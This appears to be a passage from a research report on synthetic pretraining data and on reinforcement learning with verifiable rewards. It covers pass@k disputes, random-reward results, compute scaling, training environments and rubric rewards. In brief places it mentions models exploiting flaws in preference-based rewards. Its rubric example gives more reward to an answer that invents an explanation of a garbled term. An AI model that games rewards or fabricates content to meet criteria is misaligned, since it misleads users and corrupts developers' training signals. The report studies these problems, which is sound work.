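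The theory doesn't settle whether synthetic text is useful, because it mostly concerns random samples from a model's own distribution. Developers more often give a model a page written by a person and ask for a better version, so the facts and variety come from the original page.

### Rewriting web pages

In 2024, Maini and colleagues proposed WRAP, in which a fairly small model rewrites web text and a new model trains on both the originals and the rewrites. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data-curation company DatologyAI, credits WRAP with speeding up pretraining more than threefold.

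DatologyAI then tested its own, more varied recipe, BeyondWeb, against WRAP and others. It trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. At 8 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens, web text alone gave 56.6%, WRAP 58.4%, Nvidia's Nemotron rewrites 61.1% and BeyondWeb 63.7%. The BeyondWeb model matched the web-only model's final score after 23 billion tokens, a 7.7-fold speed-up, and its speed-up over the Nemotron model was 2.7-fold.

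These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of rewriting. DatologyAI, which sells data curation, made its rewrites from a carefully selected set of pages, while the comparison model was trained on web text with little filtering. A smaller experiment in the same paper, with models of 1 billion parameters, is fairer. Models trained twice on 10 billion tokens of good web text scored 45.5%, and those trained on 20 billion tokens of different human text scored 46.2%. Models trained once on the original 10 billion tokens, along with rewritten versions, scored 49.2%, so at this scale adding rewritten pages helped more than adding new ones.

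The gains were also uneven across subjects. At 8 billion parameters, the BeyondWeb model outscored the web-only model by 16.8 points on a set of hard school science questions and by 12.8 on middle-school reading passages, but by only 2.3 on PIQA, which tests everyday physical common sense. The school tests look much like the question-and-answer text that rewriting produces.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports on over 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers measured the models' loss on held-out text, mainly 14 kinds of English text that exclude code and mathematics. With larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on natural web text alone. Models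 trained only on rewritten text were no faster.

That is perhaps the best evidence that synthetic text can help outside checkable domains, since no verifier was used on the data and its format gave it no advantage on benchmarks. The weak point is that Kang and colleagues used an unfiltered web crawl as the baseline. Rewriting junk pages into clear English achieves some of what a good filter would achieve with less compute.

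Kang and colleagues also tested textbook-style data, an approach made popular by Microsoft's Phi models, in which a model writes chapters from a few keywords or an outline, without a source page. Training on these chapters alone gave notably higher loss. A mix with one-third textbook data reached lower loss than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds never caught up. The researchers see the pattern predicted by collapse theory in the results for textbook data but no sign of it in those for rewrites, at least for a single round of training. An earlier experiment they discuss had suggested that the theory applied more generally, because 1% synthetic data was enough to cause collapse in a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple stories.

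DatologyAI's results for synthetic textbooks were more favorable. Training on Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's benchmark average by two points over web text. In a smaller test, plain summaries of web pages did nearly as well as Cosmopedia (46.7% against 47.1%), which suggests that much of the benefit comes from packing more information into each token.

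### The experiments of 2026

The most thorough comparison so far is *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The team generated more than a trillion tokens using different instructions, source pages and rewriting models. They trained models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens each and scored them on 12 benchmarks. Models this small can do little, and the best human-text collection gave an average score of 13.77 out of 100. Rewriting pages as mathematical word problems raised this to 15.31, and the best version of the final dataset, made by rewriting pages as tables with a question attached, raised it to 17.18.

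Most older rewriting styles did no better than good web text. Plain Wikipedia-style paraphrase scored 13.14, below the human-text baseline. The successful formats all restructured the original page to make its implicit relations and steps explicit.

Again the gains were uneven. The table format added 18.7 points on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answers are phrases from a passage, and this one test accounts for about 1.6 points of the overall average. On HellaSwag, which tests predictions of how an everyday scene continues, the same format scored 7.66 against 9.25 for web text. Mixing natural text back in recovered much of the loss. Niklaus and colleagues warn that matching the format of the tests more closely is different from having better data.

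Larger rewriting models hardly helped. A 1-billion-parameter model produced better training text than a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family, and larger rewriters still brought little benefit when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues also found that a 70-billion-parameter rewriter did no better than an 8-billion-parameter one. This suggests that rewriting doesn't help mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, since larger models should have more to pass on.

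Variety in the synthetic text mattered more than how closely it followed instructions. One rewriter, Qwen 3, followed the word-problem instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 texts, but in a larger sample 76% of its texts opened with the same word. Another, SmolLM2, gave a complete solution only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its text performed better. Reinforcement learning with a verifier is different because the correctness of the answer is the only training signal. The advantage of variety may not hold at larger scale, because a model that scores near the bottom of a mathematics test can't yet benefit much from correct solutions.

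The studies disagree about how much of the training text should be synthetic.

| Study | Models and training text | Best synthetic share |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Up to 1 billion parameters, up to 50 billion tokens | About 30% of rewritten text |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion parameters, 21 billion tokens | 60% to 80% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 and 6 billion parameters, about a trillion tokens | 12.5% at 3 billion, 25% at 6 billion |

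Some of the spread arises because Kang and colleagues minimised loss while Niklaus and colleagues maximised benchmark scores. Kang and colleagues expect larger models to tolerate less synthetic text, whereas *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite. Its 25% was the largest share tried with the bigger model, so the true optimum could be higher. This study is especially relevant to frontier models because it contrasts its method with distillation, which a laboratory that already has the best model cannot use.

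*It's All Training* (2026) goes furthest, using no natural web text. Its dataset, SYNTH, expands 50,000 Wikipedia articles into a full training curriculum. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions before post-training. The same model trained on web text gave no valid answers until after post-training, and even then it trailed by double digits. Yet Niklaus and colleagues had scored an earlier release of SYNTH at 10.03 on their benchmarks, well below good web text. The two results are compatible because SYNTH includes the question-and-answer behaviour that developers normally add in post-training, so it produces a usable small assistant early, while the Hugging Face benchmarks measure what a base model has learned.

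Synthetic text can also teach a model the contents of a particular set of documents. In *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on generated questions and texts about a document collection. It answered questions about the collection with a relative improvement of 4.4% over a system that looked up passages as needed. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, up to 700 million tokens. The method also worked on medical and financial material, where there are many facts but few verifiers. These results show that models can absorb supplied knowledge this way, but not that they gain better judgement in medicine or finance.

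Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have made rewriting routine. Niklaus and colleagues note that Nvidia rewrote about two trillion tokens for its Nemotron-CC collection. *BeyondWeb* lists Moonshot's Kimi K2, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and the closed model GPT-5 among the models whose makers report substantial use of rewritten text or gains from it. According to Kang and colleagues, Microsoft said of Phi-4 that synthetic text particularly helps reasoning in long training runs, when more web text adds little, but can weaken factual grounding and increase hallucination. These statements show that large developers find the method worth paying for, but not how much it contributed. Measuring that would require a second model of the same size trained without it.

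### From small models to frontier runs

The experiments support the idea that synthetic text could produce a broad jump in capability by improving base models, because rewriting lowers prediction error on ordinary English prose even when nothing checks whether the text is correct. But they mostly show that a model can reach a given level with less training. A fivefold speed-up, if it carried over in full, would equal a one-time fivefold increase in computing power. To raise the pace of progress year after year, developers would have to keep finding better recipes. The speed-up in DatologyAI's results also shrank from 7.7-fold to 2.7-fold when the competing data were already good, as frontier laboratories' data presumably are.

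The experiments are also much smaller than frontier training runs. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 6-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/500 of the number used for GPT-4. Most of the other runs were smaller still. Within the range tested, the benefit of synthetic text does not obviously shrink as models grow. DatologyAI's lead over web text was 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 points at its three model sizes, and Niklaus and colleagues found similar gains from 500 million to 6.2 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues fitted curves that predicted the loss of their 3-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%. When they extended those curves to 400 billion parameters, however, synthetic text looked less favourable for larger models. They say that their trends still need testing above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

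In small experiments, even a 1-billion-parameter rewriter may have been trained on far more text than the model it helps to train, so it can add knowledge that the source page never contained. DatologyAI concedes this about its own test in which a model continued existing documents. The benefit levels off as rewriters get larger, which is evidence against knowledge transfer as the main cause. It does not rule it out, because both small and large rewriters have usually been trained on trillions of tokens. A frontier laboratory has no more knowledgeable model to use as a rewriter, so rewriting its training text with its own best model adds clearer structure and variety, but perhaps little else.

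Scores on multiple-choice science questions, reading passages and prediction error are weak evidence of whether a model would be better at the work in dispute, such as advising on a merger, and models this small could not attempt that work. Almost all the evidence also comes from a single round of rewriting, whereas successive frontier models train partly on text from their predecessors, both by design and because model output is now common on the web. Kang and colleagues measured small losses in variety after one round, and only experiments over several generations at a useful scale could show whether those losses add up.

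## Experiments with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Synthetic text in pretraining mostly helps a model reach a given level of performance with less computing power. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has produced far larger jumps in performance, in one case more than 60 percentage points on a mathematics competition within a single training run. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds abilities the base model lacked or only makes reliable what it could already do occasionally. If it only improves reliability, the base model's abilities limit the possible gains, and progress in mathematics and programming should slow as training approaches that limit.

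### One round of training, with numbers

Most open experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which weights each attempt at a problem by how many standard deviations its score lies above or below the average for all attempts at that problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at an integral and the verifier passes four. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the four correct attempts slightly more probable and every token in the twelve wrong ones slightly less. If only one attempt passes, its weight is +3.87, so a correct attempt counts for more when fewer attempts are correct.

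Training gives every token in an attempt the same weight, so it also reinforces any unnecessary steps in a correct solution. Only comparison across thousands of problems gradually separates the useful steps from the unnecessary ones.

GRPO also limits how much a token's probability can change in one round. The program divides the token's new probability by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. With a limit of 20%, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing to the update once this ratio passes 1.2, so a token that started at 10% is not pushed higher once it passes 12%. Researchers call this clipping, and some of them attribute the surprising gains from random rewards to it.

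### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaProof

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with this procedure directly from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any worked examples. The model earned a reward for correct answers. A program checked mathematics answers against a key and ran code for competition problems against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that kept reasoning and answer in separately marked parts. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

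DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the score was 86.7%, well above the average human contestant's. The model's responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens and came to include checks, fresh starts and alternative approaches that nobody had demonstrated to it. Part of the gain coincided with a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length and both the length and the score jumped.

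R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English within one chain of thought and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added worked examples and a learned reward model that scored helpfulness. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second reinforcement learning stage, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit their flaws. The rule-based verifier had remained reliable for 10,400 steps, which is early evidence that a reliable verifier allows much longer training.

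Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had an even stricter verifier. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which is modelled on AlphaZero and writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Few mathematicians write in Lean, so exercises were scarce. According to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), the system translated 80 million statements into formal language and then learned to prove them by reinforcement learning.

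Machine translation on that scale must produce many statements that differ from the originals. This matters less for training than one would expect, because Lean checks a proof against the statement as written. A mistranslated theorem can still serve as an exercise if it is neither trivial nor unprovable. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

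Both results are now dated. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models were using reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. By 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model had begun to resolve open mathematical problems, a harder test than either competition. But R1-Zero remains unusually informative because DeepSeek published the procedure and applied it directly to a base model.

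### New ability or better odds

Even if reinforcement learning raises a model's score on competition problems from 16% to 78%, the model may not be finding any solutions that were out of its reach before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is right. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will usually fail at *k* = 1 but almost certainly succeed at *k* = 1,000.

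"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It ran similar comparisons for programming and for problems with images. With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more on every benchmark. On the quantitative benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, the success rate of single attempts at the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

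A hypothetical set of 100 problems, half easier and half harder, shows how a model can improve on average while solving fewer problems.

| | Success rate, easier half | Success rate, harder half | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

A base model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a number correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions by hand. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. Lucky guesses also cannot explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every unit test. The researchers conclude that RLVR makes good solutions more frequent but adds no new ones, whereas distillation from a stronger model does add new ones.

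The same experiments are evidence against an early plateau. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts. If the base model does set a limit on what this training can achieve, the training done in 2025 was still far below that limit.

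Liu and colleagues responded in 2025 with ProRL, in which they trained for much longer. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged training lets a model solve problems its base model could not, with the largest gains where the base model had solved few. Cheng and colleagues then looked for both effects in the same experiments. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per test problem.

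The most common result was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RLVR raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on the puzzle rose even though its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training reversed the direction of the change on one set of programming contests. Whether RLVR widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends on the base model, the training problems and the test.

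Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by their main idea, such as exhaustive search or algebraic reduction. Across 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is faster.

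This is weaker evidence of novelty than it appears, because an approach that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues make a similar point with a mathematical model in which training changes only how often an AI picks each strategy from a fixed set. Pass@N can still rise or fall, because it depends mainly on problems with a success rate near one in *N*. If training raises the success rate on such problems from one in 10,000 to one in 100, they will appear newly solvable in a test with 1,024 attempts, even though the AI has learned no new strategy.

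Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a model's solutions the gain from training arises. They ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model alongside its RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solutions, but where the two models disagreed about the most probable next token, at about 4% of positions, the program used the trained model's token. This raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually does, alone raised its success rate to 13.2%.

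The base model can therefore carry out most of a solution once something steers it at a few points. This steering does more than strengthen the base model's existing preferences. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, the success rate reached only 14.7%. A separate method that concentrates on the base model's most probable texts did not consistently improve results on AIME. The mixture of the two models also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore be an avoidable side effect.

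*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR hits a ceiling because the problems that most require new reasoning provide no training signal. It proposes using a curriculum to choose the training problems differently.

On balance, the experiments favour Yue and colleagues for short training runs on small models, with exceptions where the base model rarely succeeds. This matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because few people can use a model that is right once in 1,000 attempts, and outside checkable domains they could not even pick out the right attempt. Greater reliability also enables a model to complete long tasks. A model that completes each step 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task 12% of the time, while one that completes each step 99% of the time finishes it 82% of the time. A test of single steps that allowed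 many attempts would show no difference between the two.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B most of the improvement on MATH-500 that correct rewards did. They noticed that the model often wrote out its reasoning as program code, without running it. The share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards.

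The proposed explanation is clipping, which limits how much a training update can raise a token's probability. The 20% limit restrains rare tokens, but it can't restrain a token already at 90%, which would have to reach 108% to hit the cap. Random rewards raise and lower token probabilities equally often, so if the cap blocks increases mainly for rare tokens, the model's common habits become more common on average. In this model, the common habit was reasoning in code, which happened to be a good one.

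*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen model's gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in its pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, the same model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards produced little change or small, unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

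*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, 2026) offers a third explanation, the strength of the model. Random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers, and a strong model gives fewer wrong answers, so they harm it less. This explanation also allows for gains on uncontaminated problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model, though only on two kinds of logic task, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

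*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed answer so far. It compares two copies of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. One copy came from the end of pretraining and the other from just after the start of mid-training, a stage with selected, task-focused text. Both learned from the same attempts with the same random rewards, so neither the attempts nor the rewards could explain a difference between them. In 16 runs on attempts written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. In the later copy's best run, its score rose from 13.5% to 80%.

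A program had generated the problems, so recalled answers cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%.

The highest figures overstate the typical gain because each is the best of 16 or 32 runs. Picking the best run by its score on a test with known answers also lets information about correctness back in. The average gains are a fairer guide. They are modest but still differ between the two copies, which supports the claim that late pretraining data prepares a model for reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues also found a difference between copies when they used correct rewards. Two copies that both started at 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best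 runs, so the initial success rate alone is a poor guide to what training will achieve.

These results weaken the many 2025 studies that used Qwen models and older benchmarks. The baseline scores may also be wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model gets a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

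Contamination could also affect the pass@k dispute. If a base model has seen the test problems, many attempts give it many chances to recall an answer, so its pass@k overstates its reasoning ability. This is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, given Yue and colleagues' results for Llama and for recent programming contests. R1-Zero started from a different base model, but the 2024 AIME problems were public before DeepSeek released that model, so recall may have contributed to R1-Zero's score.

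*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) tests rewards from a judge model that outputs its confidence, and includes the random-reward control missing from earlier work. The judge's rewards raised the score on MATH-500 by 4.65 points. Random rewards, with the same data and number of steps, raised it by 0.65, which is within the range of chance. On the hardest problems, the judge's rewards raised the score from 44.8% to 51.7%, and on 60 AIME problems they worked about as well as rewards based on an answer key. Correct information clearly mattered in this experiment, though the gain was much smaller than the headline figures of 2025.

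### How far more computing power goes

Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), measured how the share of right answers grows with the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. They found an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness. A hypothetical run might have a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 1,000 hours on one graphics processor (GPU-hours) and a steepness of 1.

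| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% |

A tenfold increase in training beyond 10,000 GPU-hours would add three points, whereas the previous two tenfold increases added 16.4 points each. A developer who stopped at 10,000 GPU-hours could reasonably expect the next increase to take the score to about 73%.

Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the two fits were nearly indistinguishable. When they continued the runs to step 350, almost twice the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code flattened as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were good for mathematics and less reliable for programming and planning. Smooth improvement so far is therefore only weak evidence that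 a run will not plateau soon.

The ceiling depends on the base model and training recipe, and developers change both. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, reports that experiments by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and identifies model size as the most important factor. A large model that activates 17 billion parameters at a time outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The best available score could keep rising across successive models even if each one levels off. The experiments tested models on problems similar to those used in training, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of work.

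The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that developers can afford to keep scaling up reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning during training with the gains from more reasoning tokens each time the model answers. He estimates that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute for answering.

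Such increases were possible because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training budgets. If it takes up 1% of a budget, a hundredfold increase doubles the total, and a second one multiplies the total by about 50. Ord concludes that most further gains from this method will have to come from longer reasoning, which users pay for with every answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of this. Reasoning for longer often seems the cheaper route when it can solve a task at all. But the reply points out that Ord's data are thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3. The price of reaching a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI also holds that more reinforcement learning lets models solve some tasks that no amount of reasoning at answer time could solve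 before.

This last point repeats the pass@k dispute, and the small-model experiments only partly support it. The point about efficiency is stronger. Ord's ratio describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, and a tenfold improvement in efficiency would help as much as a tenfold larger budget. But his arithmetic about budgets still holds. The cheap early increases can happen only once, so part of the rapid progress of 2025 was probably a one-time gain.

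### The supply of tasks

Reinforcement learning also needs problems for the model to practise on. Programs can generate mathematics problems in almost any number, as they did for AlphaProof's 80 million statements and the arithmetic in the random-reward experiments. For most other work, developers need a simulated workplace with tasks and a way to score the results, which the industry calls an environment.

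ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how companies make a training environment for slide presentations. A vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint and hires experts, perhaps management consultants and designers, to write the grading criteria. The model then produces slide decks and learns from the grades. Programming environments take less expert labour. Vendors buy companies' code archives, which record old bugs and how engineers fixed them. A developer can restore a bug, let the model try to fix it, and grade the result automatically by running tests.

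Demand for reinforcement learning data and environments is large. Scale AI, a data company, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). In July, Dina (2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*) reported that insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the investors in Bespoke Labs, which makes environments. ChinaTalk estimates that American vendors sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese laboratories, including some environments. Scale AI sells this work, so its figures may overstate the trend, but the investment in Bespoke Labs and the sales to Chinese laboratories also point to strong demand.

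ChinaTalk also claims that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 share a base model and differ only in post-training. Opus 5.5 impressed Willison with its skill at balancing a strategy game. If ChinaTalk is right, post-training improved that skill, though perhaps more through expert-written criteria than through answer keys.

Differences in the cost of tasks make uneven progress more likely. An additional mathematics problem is nearly free, a programming task requires an archive of real code, and an office task requires a replica of the software and a panel of experts. Scale AI's head of environments also told Kantrowitz that models generalise only to a limited degree from the tasks they train on, so developers have to keep buying new ones. Models that could build good environments themselves would remove much of this cost. Like an evaluation, an environment needs a task and a fair way to score it,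 and in November 2026 METR's staff reportedly found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

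## Experiments on carry-over to tasks without an answer key

If training on mathematics and code also made models better at writing, advice and other open-ended work, developers could avoid much of the cost of building environments for that work. In experiments, small models show some carry-over. Training directly on open-ended tasks improves performance on them considerably more, but it relies on judge models, which can reward the wrong things.

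### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most models that excelled at mathematics had not improved in other areas. The training method was the best predictor of whether gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of them.

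Those models also differed in size and training data, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One version imitated a larger model's solutions, after the researchers had removed those with wrong final answers. The other tried to solve the problems itself and received a reward for each right answer (RLVR).

| Average score on four tests | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
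|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as code and science | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0.)

The likely explanation is that imitation trains the model to reproduce every word of another model's text, whereas reinforcement learning raises the probability of text the model already writes. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's token probabilities much less than imitation did. It mainly affected logical connectives such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed the probabilities of many words irrelevant to the task.

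The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence of broad carry-over than it looks. The four tests cover questions about a conversation, common sense about time, instruction following and the detection of invented facts. A program can mark the answers to all four, and none involves writing an essay or giving advice. Well over half of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the conversation test, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. A base model that scores 10 on such questions may often fail to answer in the expected form, so part of the gain could come from better formatting. The instruction-following score barely changed, rising from 69.2 to 70.0.

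### Training on conversation instead

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured open-ended conversation directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 questions and varied the questions and the reward separately. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, which is trained on human preferences to score a whole response without a reference answer. They tested conversation with AlpacaEval 2, which reports the percentage of questions on which a judge model prefers the tested model's response to a fixed competitor's, adjusted for response length.

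| Training questions | Reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, with known answers | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects, with known answers | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Open-ended chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier improved conversation a good deal, but less than half as much as training on chat did. Training on chat improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was never given an answer key.

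Training on more checkable questions did not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. With chat questions, the score kept rising, from 34.8 after training on 1,000 questions to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the larger sets also meant more training steps. This suggests that training on checkable tasks gives an initial improvement in conversation, but more of the same training does not add to it.

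The experiment also supports Huan and colleagues' finding on imitation. A 4-billion-parameter model trained to imitate worked mathematics solutions scored 5.2 on AlpacaEval 2, about the same as the base model, and its MATH-500 score fell to 65.8.

The size of chat training's advantage depends heavily on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge, the score for mathematics training fell from 29.9 to 8.9 and the score for chat training fell from 61.2 to 21.9. Chat training still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. No people rated the responses. A reward model built from human preferences is probably closer to what AlpacaEval 2 measures than a mathematics verifier is, so the benchmark somewhat favored chat training.

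Developers usually combine training on verifiable rewards with training on judged rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites an experiment in which the mixture beat either alone. Yin and colleagues found a trade-off instead. Training on half mathematics with a verifier and half chat with a reward model gave their best MATH-500 score from a single stage of training, 81.0, but only 46.5 on AlpacaEval 2.

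### One rubric, from criteria to training signal

A reward model gives one number without stating what earned it. A rubric lists the criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. In the simplest version, a judge model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

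$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion, "the answer matches the key", this is the same as RLVR.

One question in their science data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, what role solubility constants ($K_{sp}$) play, and how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. "Immulcifiers" is not a standard chemical term and is probably a garbled "emulsifiers". The table applies the paper's rubric and weights to four invented answers. Answer A is correct and states that "immulcifier" has no meaning. Answer B is correct and longer, but includes a made-up explanation of immulcifiers. Answer C names the right solvent but treats boric acid as an ionic compound, and Answer D names the wrong solvent.

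| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ethanol dissolves more | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explains this by polarity | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Puts $K_{sp}$ in context | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Explains immulcifiers, with an example | 0.7 | no | yes | no | no |
| Analyses the chemical properties | 0.7 | yes | yes | no | no |
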